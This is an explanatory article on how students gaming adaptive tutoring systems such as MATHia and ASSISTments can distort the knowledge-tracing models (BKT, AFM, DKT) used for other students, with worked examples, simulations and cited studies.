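# Fairness and educational equity when adaptive learning systems are trained on data from students who game them

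## How adaptive learning systems estimate knowledge, and what counts as gaming

An adaptive learning system is software that estimates what a student knows and uses the estimate to choose the next exercise or hint, or to decide when the student should stop. The estimate comes from a statistical model, which developers usually fit to the answers of many earlier students. Some students game these systems, which means they try to succeed by exploiting how the software works instead of learning the material. They may guess rapidly, click through the hints until the answer appears, or try one option after another, and their answers are logged along with everyone else's.

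Research on gaming long focused on detecting it and on how it affects the students who game. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises two wider concerns. Gamed records could make the models less accurate for students who don't game, whether they find the material easy or hard, and gaming could earn higher scores than honest work. Either effect would make education less equitable. How likely these effects are depends on how the software estimates knowledge from answers and on which behaviour counts as gaming.

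### One student in one lesson

MATHia, formerly called Cognitive Tutor, is Carnegie Learning's mathematics program for middle and high schools. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Each problem has several steps, and each step exercises a narrow skill. The student types an answer or asks for a hint, and the software immediately marks the step and updates the probability that the student knows that skill. The student gets more problems until this probability reaches 0.95 for every skill in the lesson, then moves on to the next lesson.

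The figure of 0.95 is a mastery threshold, the estimated probability of knowing a skill at which the system moves the student on. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) lists thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 in earlier work, and its own data from a mathematics tutor used in several African countries support 0.98. Many large platforms use no model and instead count correct answers in a row or calculate the success rate over the last few attempts. In 2008, ASSISTments, another mathematics system that appears often in this research, drew problems from preset lists rather than choosing them based on students' knowledge, so a guessed answer could distort the log without changing which problem came next.

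The way a system scores hints affects its estimate of a student's knowledge. In the 2005 Cognitive Tutor, asking for a hint before trying a step counted as a wrong answer and lowered the estimate. By 2021, only the last hint, which gives the answer away, counted as a wrong answer. A right answer after the first hint now raises the estimate as much as a right answer without help, and a right answer after a middle hint leaves it unchanged. The same actions can therefore lead to different estimates in different versions of the software.

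### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating a student's changing knowledge from a sequence of right and wrong answers. MATHia does this with Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). In BKT a student either knows a skill or does not. Nobody can observe which, so the software keeps a probability, L, and revises it after each answer. The revision uses four parameters per skill:

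- the prior, the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise;
- learning (T), the probability that a student who does not know the skill acquires it at a given exercise;
- guess (G), the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- slip (S), the probability of a wrong answer with it.

Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, a survey of the field, give the equations. After a right answer the new probability is

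L(right) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The numerator is the probability that the student knew the skill and did not slip. The denominator adds the other way of getting a right answer, which is to lack the skill and guess well. After a wrong answer the same reasoning gives

L(wrong) = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Either result then goes through one more step, because the student may have learned something from the exercise:

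L(next) = L(after answer) + [1 − L(after answer)]·T

Suppose the estimate is 0.5, with a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. After a right answer, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the denominator is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the estimate rises to about 0.82. Accounting for a learning probability of 0.1 raises it to 0.84. A second right answer takes it to 0.96, past the threshold. A student who lacks the skill would guess both answers correctly about 4 percent of the time, so some such students will pass this threshold by luck.

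A wrong answer at the start makes the road longer. With the same parameters, the student needs three right answers to recover:

| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| right | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| right | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| right | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The standard model has no forgetting, so the learning step can only raise the estimate.

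### What students share and what belongs to one student

In these equations, each student has their own L, which changes with every answer they give. The prior, T, G and S are set for each skill and are the same for every student who practises it.

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a study in which 25 students learned Lisp from a tutor that modelled 35 rules. The model's parameters came from a previous study's data and varied by rule but not by student. Each student did at least 40 required exercises, then extra ones until the estimate for every rule reached 0.95. Students did between 1 and 49 extra exercises, so the estimates led to very different amounts of practice.

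Corbett and Anderson also saw a weakness in using the same parameters for every student. When they fitted separate parameters for students who did well and badly on the final quiz, the prior averaged 0.63 in the stronger group and 0.49 in the weaker one. Shared parameters fall between the two groups' values, so they probably make the estimate too low for strong students, who then practise more than they need, and too high for weak students, who move on too early. This can happen even when no one games the system. Later versions of BKT add student-specific parameters to reduce the error, and fitting each student's learning rate has improved accuracy more than fitting each student's prior.

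Developers can choose the shared values by hand or fit them. Zhang and colleagues used a crude fit, trying every combination of the four parameters on a fine grid and keeping the one whose predictions came closest to the recorded answers. They used only the first attempt at each problem and capped guess and slip at 0.3 to prevent senseless values. The available information also limits the fit. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* points out that the name BKT covers two models, one that describes a group's average performance and one that follows an individual's answers. The group's average curve depends on only three independent quantities, so it cannot determine all four parameters by itself.

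A student who guesses two answers correctly raises only the system's estimate of his own knowledge. Those guesses affect other students' estimates only if developers later refit the shared parameters on logs that contain them. This could rarely happen in the early Cognitive Tutors, because experts set most parameter values by judgment. Data-driven values are now frequent in MATHia, and Levin and colleagues report that companies refit BKT models often. Refitting makes contamination possible, meaning that the training data can include records that do not reflect what students know.

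### Two other models

The additive factors model (AFM) is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of influences into a probability between 0 and 1. For an exercise on one skill the sum is

θ + β + γN

where θ is the student's general ability, β is how easy the skill is, γ is how much each attempt helps, and N is the number of attempts the student has already made on the skill. An exercise that needs several skills adds a β + γN for each. With θ at 0, β at −0.5 and γ at 0.2, the predicted chance of a right answer is 38 percent at first and 62 percent after five attempts. Students share β and γ; θ and N are their own. N goes up by one whether an attempt was right or wrong, so at a given θ the model predicts the same improvement for a student who clicked through five exercises as for one who worked them out. AFM also gives no direct verdict on mastery. Its usual product is a set of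 parameters that describe skills and learning rates.

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the named parameters with a recurrent neural network. The network summarises a student's history in a list of numbers called the hidden state. After each exercise, it updates this state with the new answer and uses it to compute the probability of a right answer for every skill. An answer about fractions can thus change the prediction for decimals, which standard BKT does not allow. Like BKT, DKT separates shared values (the network's weights) from individual ones (each student's hidden state), but the weights have no plain meaning. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) repeats the common criticisms that DKT is hard to interpret and gives inconsistent predictions for similar states of knowledge. Networks built on attention, the mechanism behind large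 language models, have since taken the lead on benchmarks, though specialised models still outperform large language models at this task.

A threshold also means different things in the two families. BKT estimates the probability that a student knows a skill, while DKT estimates the probability that the next answer will be right. In the worked example, a student who certainly knows the skill still slips one time in ten, so that student would never reach a threshold of 0.95 on the chance of a right answer. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, measured the difference on ASSISTments data from 2009. At a threshold of 0.80, 89 percent of practice sequences (one student on one skill) reached mastery under BKT and 11 percent under DKT.

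### How researchers score the models

Most comparisons of these models report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, a model might predict 0.9 and 0.6 for two answers that turn out right, and 0.7 and 0.3 for two that turn out wrong. It ranks three of the four possible right-wrong pairs correctly (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

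On the ASSISTments data, Meng and colleagues found an AUC of 0.57 for BKT and 0.75 for DKT. *DIKT* (2026) reports 0.83 for the newer deep model it presents and 0.65 for BKT on the same benchmark. BKT's scores differ between the two papers because researchers prepare the data differently, so results are hard to compare across studies. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) found that BKT's AUC also varied by question type, with 0.77 on fill-in-the-blank problems and between 0.57 and 0.66 on three other types. The same study found that the deep models' lead shrinks as students practise more, so part of it comes from better initial predictions about new students.

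AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. If every prediction fell by a third, AUC would stay the same, but many students would no longer reach the mastery threshold. A small change in AUC can therefore accompany a large change in which students advance. BKT remains common in working systems despite its lower scores, largely because teachers can read its output directly.

### What counts as gaming

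Tait, Hartley and Anderson described gaming as early as 1973, in students working at teletype machines. In *Gaming the System*, Baker recalls holding a contest to replace "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student. The winning entry, "gaming the system", appeared in print in 2004. That year Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, defined gaming as trying to get right answers and advance through the curriculum by systematically exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) defines it more broadly, as trying to succeed "by exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material". This definition also covers educational games and course forums, where students have posted irrelevant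 messages to get credit for participating.

Under both definitions, gaming means using some feature of the software to get ahead. In tutoring systems, students usually do this in one of three ways.

Hint abuse is clicking quickly through a series of hints to copy the answer. The hints become more specific as the student requests more. The first may restate the goal and the last gives the answer, so a student can reach the answer in a few seconds. MATHia now briefly delays each hint after the first to discourage this.

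Rapid guessing means answering too fast to have read and considered the question. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that links answers given in under five seconds to guessing, or under three seconds when there is little to read. These cutoffs are rough, since a student who knows the multiplication tables can answer in two seconds without guessing.

A student can exploit instant marking by trying answers systematically, entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on or ticking each box in turn, until the software accepts one. The log then shows a run of wrong answers followed by a right one. A system that counts only first attempts will record a single wrong answer.

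### Where the definition gets difficult

The title of Baker and colleagues' 2004 paper calls gaming off-task behaviour, a label Baker has since regretted. A student who chats or stares out of the window stops working and usually leaves only a pause in the log, whereas a student who games the system leaves answers. The two behaviours also related differently to learning. In the classrooms studied in the 2004 paper, how often students gamed correlated with their post-test scores at −0.38, while none of the off-task behaviours showed a statistically significant correlation.

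Wrong answers are weak evidence of gaming. A student who knows the skill may mistype, which BKT accounts for with its slip parameter. Another may practise seriously for a long time without reaching mastery. In the 2004 study, the eight most frequent gamers all scored 17 percent or less on the pre-test, but so did 24 students whom the observers never saw gaming. A detector that treated failure as gaming would have flagged three struggling students for every gamer.

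Asking for help is not a reliable sign of gaming either. A student who reads a first hint, thinks, and then solves the step is using the software as intended. Even a student who skips straight to the last hint may be studying the solution, as one might study a worked example in a textbook. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked for such students in the logs of a geometry tutor. They estimated how long each student spent thinking about final hints by taking the time between hint and answer, subtracting typing time, and adding an estimate of the time spent reflecting afterwards. Among 18 students, this measure correlated with learning gain at 0.48, against 0.23 for total time on the task. In a second group of 19, who had to justify their answers, the correlation was 0.41. The samples are small, and more diligent students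 may simply both think more and learn more. Still, the result is a good reason not to label every jump to the last hint as gaming.

By the 2008 definition, the student who studies the solution to learn is not gaming. The student's answer can still distort the training data, because typing an answer after reading the solution does not show that the student could have produced it unaided. If the software counts it as correct, the record overstates the student's knowledge. Copying from a classmate has the same effect, though Baker and colleagues would call that cheating because it breaks a rule, whereas gaming uses a loophole. Some students also enter nonsense for fun, with no wish to advance, and their wrong answers may understate what they know. Contamination therefore includes records from students who never gamed, but excludes gamed answers that happen to match what the student knows.

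Gaming can also take mental effort. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, asked ten university students to think aloud while they worked with a chemistry tutor. Two researchers labelled short stretches of the log, called clips, as gaming or not. Students spoke an average of 105 words in the gaming clips and 74 in the others. While gaming, they were more likely to talk through information on the screen and less likely to plan. An earlier term for this is "self-regulated non-learning", in which the student actively manages the work, but with the aim of finishing it. The study shows that effortful gaming exists, but a sample of ten students, nearly all of them undergraduates, provides little evidence of how common it is among schoolchildren.

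### How common gaming is

The most familiar estimate, from Baker and colleagues in 2008, is that 10 to 40 percent of students gamed at least some of the time in the systems researchers had studied. This is a share of students, but it is easily misread as a share of the data. In the 2004 classrooms, 24 percent of 70 students gamed at least once while an observer was watching, yet students spent only 3 percent of their time gaming. About 11 percent gamed in more than a tenth of their observations.

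The share of students seen gaming also depends on how long observers watch. In 2004, observers watched each student about eight times, for 20 seconds each time, and recorded 24 percent of students gaming. If every student had gamed exactly 3 percent of the time, the observers would have caught about 22 percent. Longer observation would have raised the figure without any change in behaviour. These estimates are a poor basis for comparing schools or systems unless the observers watched for the same length of time.

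Newer studies mostly count clips. Levin and colleagues found gaming in 5.5 percent of clips from 2005 Cognitive Tutor logs and 5.2 percent of clips from 2021 MATHia logs. The later figure comes from only 31 gaming clips out of 594, so the data are consistent with a rate of about 3.5 to 7 percent, but there is no sign of a large change over 16 years of redesign. Zhang and colleagues report rates of 3 to 10 percent for many past studies, and 20 to 40 percent for tutors that, like theirs, use hints to lead students through a problem step by step. The rate in their own small sample was 33 percent. Much of this variation seems to come from the design of the software, which is also a suspected cause of gaming.

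When developers fit a model to pooled logs, the share of records that come from gaming matters more than the share of students who game. Clips give only a rough estimate of the share of records. Students who guess rapidly log more attempts per minute than students who think, so gaming that takes up 3 percent of class time may produce well over 3 percent of logged attempts. Most of that surplus disappears if developers keep only first attempts. A clip that coders label as gaming may also contain some honest answers. The 5 percent that recurs in the MATHia data is a reasonable starting figure for that system, but it is probably too low for tutors that offer more hints and smaller steps.

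## How one student's gaming can change the estimates for another

When developers refit BKT on logs that include gaming, the gamed answers enter the pooled data for a skill and change the fitted prior, learning, guess or slip value. The software then uses those values to estimate an ordinary student's knowledge from her answers, and she practises for longer or shorter than she should.

### How gamed answers move the parameters

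*Searching for Learning* (Gavarny, 2011) describes a common way of fitting BKT. The program starts with arbitrary values for the four parameters and uses them to estimate when each student knew the skill. It then chooses new values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible given those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Its only input is a list of right and wrong answers, so the program treats a gamed answer the same as an honest one.

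Which parameter changes depends on where the gamed answers fall in the sequence. Right answers scattered among wrong ones look like lucky guesses and tend to raise the guess parameter. Right answers from the first exercise onward look like prior knowledge. Wrong answers late in a run of right ones look like slips, and a long run of wrong answers with no improvement tends to lower the learning parameter. These are tendencies, because different combinations of the four parameter values can fit the same answers almost equally well.

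Scoring rules also affect the estimates. If a system counts the final hint as a wrong answer, as MATHia does, a student who knows the skill but clicks through the hints to the answer will have a record that understates his knowledge.

*Tracing Knowledge and Engagement in Parallel* (Schultz, 2015) gives an example of a parameter that seems to reflect disengagement. In a version of BKT that allows forgetting, one student's estimate fell as if he were unlearning the skill, but from the eighth problem on he had clicked through all the multiple-choice options. A similar pattern appeared in pooled data from 285 students working on perimeters in Wayang Outpost, a multiple-choice mathematics tutor. The fitted model implied that knowledge declined over the first five problems, and a separate model based on quick guesses, hint use and repeated attempts implied that engagement declined over the same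 problems.

Students are unlikely to forget a skill within five problems, so falling engagement is the more plausible cause. Wayang Outpost also adjusts the difficulty of its problems, so harder problems may explain some of the wrong answers. Software that used the fitted forgetting rate would apply it to every student on that topic, including those who worked seriously throughout. Standard BKT has no forgetting parameter, so the same wrong answers would instead affect the estimates of its other four parameters.

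Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) fits each skill separately, so gaming distorts estimates only for the skills that students gamed. Deep knowledge tracing shares its weights across skills, so gaming on one skill could in principle also distort estimates for other skills.

### Three shifts and their effects

The table uses a skill with a prior of 0.3, a learning probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2, a slip probability of 0.1 and a mastery threshold of 0.95. It shows how many right answers in a row a student needs to reach the threshold, first with these values and then after contamination has raised one of them. The increases are illustrative and do not come from a real system.

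| Parameters | Estimate after each right answer | Right answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| original values | 0.69, 0.92, 0.98 | 3 |
| guess raised to 0.35 | 0.57, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 | 4 |
| prior raised to 0.5 | 0.84, 0.96 | 2 |

A higher guess value makes each right answer weaker evidence of knowledge, so an ordinary student who knows the skill has to solve a fourth problem that teaches her nothing new. The course notes *KT Learning Lab 1* attribute a cap of 0.3 on guess to Corbett and Anderson and a looser one of 0.5 to Baker and colleagues. The tighter cap would not prevent the extra problem here, because with guess at 0.3, three right answers bring the estimate to 0.946, just short of the threshold.

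A higher prior has the opposite effect, reducing the number of right answers needed from three to two. A student who lacks the skill is then more likely to pass by guessing. If her real chance of guessing correctly is 0.2 and she learns nothing along the way, her chance of passing on her first answers rises from 0.8 percent to 4 percent. If she passes, she moves on to material that assumes a skill she doesn't have.

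Records that overstate knowledge can therefore harm other students by leaving them with too much practice or too little. The excess may arise when copied answers scattered through a log raise the guess value, and the shortfall when copying from the first exercise onwards raises the prior.

Suppose that contamination raises slip from 0.1 to 0.3. A wrong answer when the estimate is 0.9 then lowers it to 0.77 instead of 0.53, before the learning step. This difference affects the amount of practice only if it changes when the student crosses the threshold. If it does, it can help a student who made a careless mistake and harm one whose earlier right answers were lucky. At a threshold of 0.95, the student needs two more right answers under either slip value, because a higher slip value also makes right answers less informative. At a threshold of 0.9, a student at 0.89 who gives a wrong answer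 needs two right answers to pass under the original slip value but only one under the higher value.

### What gaming does to a shared learning rate

Gaming data exist only for the fourth parameter, learning. In *The Fine-Grained Impact of Gaming (?) on Learning*, Gong, Beck and colleagues (2010) studied 343 eighth-grade students who solved 193,259 ASSISTments problems covering 106 skills. They flagged gaming with three rules: repeated answers less than two seconds apart, actions taken before the student could have read the text at 400 words per minute, and reaching the final hint on three consecutive questions. They then fitted a version of BKT with separate priors and learning rates for gamed and ungamed problems.

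The detector flagged gaming on about 15 percent of problems. The mean learning rate across skills was 0.207 without gaming and 0.017 with it, a twelvefold difference. The medians were 0.158 and 0.003, a difference of about fiftyfold. The prior was also lower when students gamed, at 0.17 compared with 0.54.

Gong and colleagues also fitted a model to each student and divided the students into three equal groups by how much they gamed. The heaviest gamers, who gamed on a third of their problems, had a median learning rate of 0.114 on the problems they did not game, compared with 0.219 for the lightest gamers. On gamed problems, the rates were 0.021 for the heaviest gamers and 0.089 for the lightest. Students who game a lot therefore contribute data with little improvement on gamed problems and slower learning on the rest.

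If developers fitted one learning rate to all these problems, a simple weighted average of the two means would put it at about 0.18 instead of 0.207. Gamed answers can have this effect even when they accurately reflect what a student knows. A student who lacks a skill and clicks through five problems leaves five wrong answers, which correctly show that he lacks it. But because he did not practise, those answers distort the model's estimate of how much five problems of honest practice would teach.

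In the example above, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 delays ordinary students who make mistakes early and then learn. A student who gets the first problem wrong needs four right answers afterwards instead of three, while a student who answers everything correctly still needs three.

Learning may not be quite as flat as these figures imply. The three rules mostly catch wrong answers, and the model uses the same guess and slip values for gamed and ungamed problems. If a student knew the skill but clicked through anyway, the model would tend to count his wrong answers as missing knowledge. It also links gaming on one problem to learning from the previous problem, which Gong and colleagues themselves found "somewhat troubling", so a wrong answer on a gamed problem is part of the evidence for how much the student had just learned.

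The choice of detector also matters. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system…* (2023) applied a previously validated detector and found that the behaviour it flagged was associated with higher learning for a large proportion of students. Gaming probably lowers a pooled learning rate in data like those from ASSISTments, but the drop from 0.207 to 0.18 is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

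### A simulation of slow and fast learners

To measure the weakness that Corbett and Anderson had seen in shared parameters, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated two kinds of student. Slow learners had a 0.05 chance of learning a skill at each exercise, and fast learners had a 0.3 chance. All started without the skill and had guess and slip probabilities of 0.2. The researchers fitted one BKT model to 200 students, each equally likely to be slow or fast, who did 20 exercises each. They then used the model to decide when 5,000 new slow learners and 5,000 new fast learners should stop practising, and compared it with other stopping rules.

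| Rule for stopping | Slow learners left without the skill | Fast learners left without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pooled BKT model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| the true BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
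| AFM, refitted to each student's own answers | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

Extra exercises are those that students did after they had already learned the skill. Compared with the true models, the pooled model released more slow learners too early and gave fast learners almost two extra exercises each. It still did far better than giving every student the same number of exercises, which would take about 46 extra exercises per student to make the gap between the groups as small.

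The simulation mixed students who learned at different speeds. None of them gamed, and their answers reflected what they knew, apart from ordinary guesses and slips. Pooling works the same way when some students game, but the simulation's percentages don't estimate the harm from gaming.

The pooled learning rate came out at 0.096, much closer to the slow learners' 0.05 than to the midpoint of 0.175. A learning rate describes students who don't yet have the skill, and slow learners spend longer without it. Over 20 exercises in this simulation, a slow learner lacks the skill for about 13 on average and a fast learner for about 3. Weighting the two rates by those numbers gives roughly 0.10, close to the fitted value.

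Students who game and learn almost nothing would carry extra weight for the same reason. If 5 percent of students gamed every exercise and learned at 0.017, the rate Gong and colleagues found, while the rest learned at 0.207, the same weighting over 20 exercises would give a pooled rate of about 0.18. This assumes that nobody knew the skill at the start. These students would lower the rate as much as gaming on 15 percent of problems did in the simple average. Few students game all the time, so this is an upper bound on the effect of that share of students.

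Pooling can also distort parameters that are the same across groups. No simulated student knew the skill at the start, yet the fitted prior was 0.071, because a prior slightly above zero helped the model fit the students who learned quickly. Gaming that affects only learning could likewise change the fitted prior, and therefore the number of right answers a student needs to reach mastery.

The simulation also suggests that, with a lower learning rate, ordinary students would be in the fast learners' position, doing more exercises than necessary but rarely leaving without the skill. The students who gamed would be more likely to move on too early. Gaming could accidentally help ordinary students who learn slowly. A pooled rate is already too high for them, so a lower one would be closer to their own and give them more of the practice they need.

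A rule that ends practice after a set number of right answers in a row has no fitted parameters, so other students' gaming can't contaminate it. But in the simulation, stopping after three in a row left more slow learners without the skill than the pooled model did, and stopping after five roughly doubled the extra practice. A developer who dropped a fitted model to avoid gamed data could easily do more harm than the gaming.

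### Whether large samples dilute the damage

Platforms fit their models to thousands or millions of answers, usually only a small share of which are gamed. Collecting more data reduces random error but leaves that share unchanged. If 5 percent of a thousand answers are gamed, and students behave the same way next year, 5 percent of a million answers will be gamed too. The model's estimates will be more precise but just as distorted.

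Dilution thus depends on gaming being a small share of the data for each skill, because BKT fits its parameters skill by skill. In the ASSISTments data that Schultz used, gaming ranged from 4 percent of practice opportunities on reading tables to 35 percent on equations. Her broad definition counted any answer in under four seconds and any use of all the hints as gaming, so it must have included some honest students. Even so, the rates varied so much between skills that a low average for the whole system is weak evidence that gaming is rare on any one skill.

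Gaming is also more common among students who are not learning. Gong's dissertation, *Student Modeling in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2014), applied rules like those of the 2010 study to about 140,000 ASSISTments problems and flagged 4 percent as gaming. The share was 11 percent in practice sequences that did not lead to mastery and just over 1 percent in sequences that did. Unsuccessful sequences affect the estimated learning rate most.

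Copied answers push the prior up and clicked-through answers push it down, so the errors may partly cancel. This is a better argument for dilution than sample size. But it protects ordinary students only if the errors balance within each skill, and even when they cancel in the prior, both can raise guess and slip. Liu and colleagues have simulated several kinds of gaming to test how much such records reduce accuracy.

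### Models that adapt to each student

A model with individual parameters, rather than ones that students share, might keep one student's gaming from harming another, but many such models don't help with a new student. They estimate a student's parameters from his own logged answers and then hold them fixed. A new student has no log, so the software must start her on values that come from other people.

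*Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) proposes Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model that adapts while the student works. The software holds several candidate sets of parameters instead of one, and weights each by the probability that it describes this student. After every answer, it multiplies each set's weight by the probability that the set had assigned to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its estimate of the student's knowledge is the weighted average of the estimates from all the sets.

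The slow and fast learners from the simulation can serve as two candidate sets, each with a starting weight of 0.5. Neither kind of student knows the skill at first, so the probability of a right answer is 0.2 under both sets, and the first answer does not change the weights. At the second exercise, the probability of a right answer is 0.23 under the slow set and 0.38 under the fast set. If the student answers correctly, the weights become 0.38 for slow and 0.62 for fast. Another right answer raises the fast set's weight to 0.76. By then the estimate of her knowledge is 0.55 under the slow set and 0.94 under the fast set, so the combined estimate is 0.85.

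The adaptive model assumes that a student's parameters are the same for every skill, so the weights carry over from one skill to the next. Its advantage over a pooled model should therefore grow as students practice more skills, and it did in simulations by Tschiatschek and colleagues. With one skill to learn, the two models performed about equally well. With 20 skills, slow learners learned 94.5 percent of them and fast learners 99.7 percent under the pooled model, while both groups learned 96.7 percent under the adaptive model. Fast learners needed about 120 exercises under the adaptive model, down from 170 under the pooled model, while slow learners did 493, up from 467.

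These results came from favourable conditions, since the candidate sets included the exact parameters of both groups. Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried a medium learner, with a learning rate of 0.18, whose parameters were not among the candidates. Under the adaptive model, this student acquired 94.2 percent of 20 skills in 168 exercises, compared with 97.8 percent in 184 exercises under the correct model. The adaptive model stopped her practice a little early but still worked reasonably well. However, developers would normally take the candidate sets from logs, which gaming could also distort. If every candidate had an inflated guess value, changing the weights could not correct it.

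Individual parameters also fail when the model is wrong about how people learn. BKT assumes that a student acquires a skill all at once. Doroudi and Brunskill ran a second simulation in which students improved gradually, as AFM assumes. When the pooled BKT model declared mastery, slow learners had a 49 percent chance of answering the next problem correctly and fast learners had a 60 percent chance. With a separate BKT model fitted to each group, the chances were 45 and 56 percent, so the gap was still 11 points. Doroudi and Brunskill also note that in Corbett and Anderson's later experiments with individual parameters, weaker students still scored lower on the final test, although the model had predicted mastery for nearly everyone.

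Gaming is intermittent, but Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates parameters that stay fixed for each student. If a student clicks through a dull lesson and then works honestly on the next, the model would start the second lesson with too much weight on the slow set of parameters. The model may keep his gaming from affecting other students' estimates, but it would still affect his own in later lessons.

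A learning rate that varies with behaviour suits this pattern better. Gong and colleagues gave gamed problems a separate rate. Gavarny extended the idea by using seven measures of behaviour, including gaming and time taken, to estimate the probability that a student was in a state likely to lead to learning. Her model fitted the ASSISTments data better than standard BKT. With a separate rate, a student who clicks through a lesson has less influence on the rate the software applies to honest practice. How well this protects other students depends on how accurately the detector distinguishes gaming from struggling.

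## How much accuracy is lost: evidence from simulated gaming and from testing

Gaming can push a model's parameters up or down, but small worked examples cannot show how much accuracy a real model loses. Measuring the loss requires two versions of the same data, one with more gaming than the other. Liu and colleagues produced such pairs by adding simulated gaming to real logs from two mathematics tutors. Testing researchers have worked longer on a similar problem, in which examinees who guess rapidly distort the statistics that describe test questions.

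### Adding gaming to real logs

The method comes from computer security, where data poisoning means putting misleading records into training data to damage a model. Students who game don't intend to do this, but simulating their behaviour this way lets researchers choose the amount and kind of gaming in the data, without having to label real gaming by hand.

Liu and colleagues trained BKT, AFM and DKT on two datasets. The larger has 942,752 records from 1,709 American middle-school students who used ASSISTments between 2004 and 2006, and it covers 101 mathematical concepts. The smaller has 240,237 actions by 59 high-school students who learned algebra with a Cognitive Tutor over a school year, and it covers 87 skills. The models' input for each record was the student's identity, the skill the exercise used, and whether the answer was right.

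The simulation covered three kinds of behaviour:

- Random errors stand for rapid guessing and careless play. The program turns right answers into wrong ones and sets the response time to one second.
- For hint abuse, it inserts three to five hint requests, up to a second apart, and then a right answer half a second later. It leaves out the answer after half of the hint requests.
- For systematic trial, it creates several quick wrong answers followed by a right one.

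The researchers simulated each behaviour at poisoning ratios of 5, 25 and 50 percent. They trained the models on 80 percent of the data, with the simulated gaming added, and tested them on the other 20 percent, which they left unaltered.

They divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. In the split by student, nobody in the test set appears in the training set, as when a company trains a model on one year's students and uses it with the next year's. In the split by skill, a random fifth of the students who practised each skill go into the test set for that skill, so the same student can be in the training data for fractions and the test data for decimals. Only the split by student clearly measures harm to other students, because a loss of accuracy in the split by skill may come partly from worse predictions about the students whose records the program altered.

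### Results by behaviour

Random errors lowered AUC by 15.2 percent on average. This is a relative drop, so a model that started at 0.75 would end at about 0.64. Since random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, that model would lose almost half of its advantage over guessing. For comparison, *KeenKT* (2025), which presents a new knowledge tracing model, reports AUC improvements of at most 5.85 percent.

The losses depended heavily on the model and the split. With random errors at 50 percent, AFM lost 28 percent on the Cognitive Tutor data split by skill, enough to lower a score of 0.75 to 0.54. At the same ratio, it lost 7.5 percent on the ASSISTments data split by student. DKT lost up to 23.8 percent on the ASSISTments data when split by skill and 18.2 percent when split by student.

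Hint abuse lowered AUC by only 1.83 percent on average. Liu and colleagues simulated it only in the ASSISTments data, on the grounds that the other system had no hint button, although Cognitive Tutors of that period did offer hints. Their text gives these changes in AUC:

| Model and split | 5% ratio | 25% ratio | 50% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM, by skill | −6.82% | −7.74% | −8.60% |
| AFM, by student | +0.18% | +1.23% | +0.88% |
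| BKT, by student | +0.83% | −2.32% | −0.33% |
| DKT, by student | −0.13% | −0.27% | −0.66% |

AFM lost nearly 7 percent at the lowest ratio, but only in the split by skill. For students absent from the training data, hint abuse at 5 percent changed AUC by less than 1 percent in every model, and two of the three improved slightly. BKT's AUC rose, fell and then mostly recovered as the ratio grew. More gaming should not produce that pattern, so some of these differences are probably chance variation of a percentage point or two.

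Systematic trial made almost no difference on average. The largest change reported in the text is a 5.17 percent loss for AFM on the ASSISTments data split by skill, and the same model gained 0.35 percent when the data were split by student. Liu and colleagues suggest that BKT treats systematic trial as ordinary guesses and slips and that DKT learns it as a regular pattern.

Systematic trial can do harm even if AUC stays stable. Two wrong answers followed by a right one look like fast learning, so a model fitted to many such sequences could overestimate how much each exercise teaches. In the earlier example of a skill with a prior of 0.3, raising the learning probability from 0.1 to 0.3 would let a student reach the mastery threshold after two right answers instead of three, and some students would move on without having learned the skill.

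### The 5 percent condition

Of the three ratios, 5 percent is closest to the amount of gaming that coders have found in MATHia, and it is the most informative about a gaming minority. The average loss of 15.2 percent also includes the 25 and 50 percent conditions, so it does not measure the loss at 5 percent.

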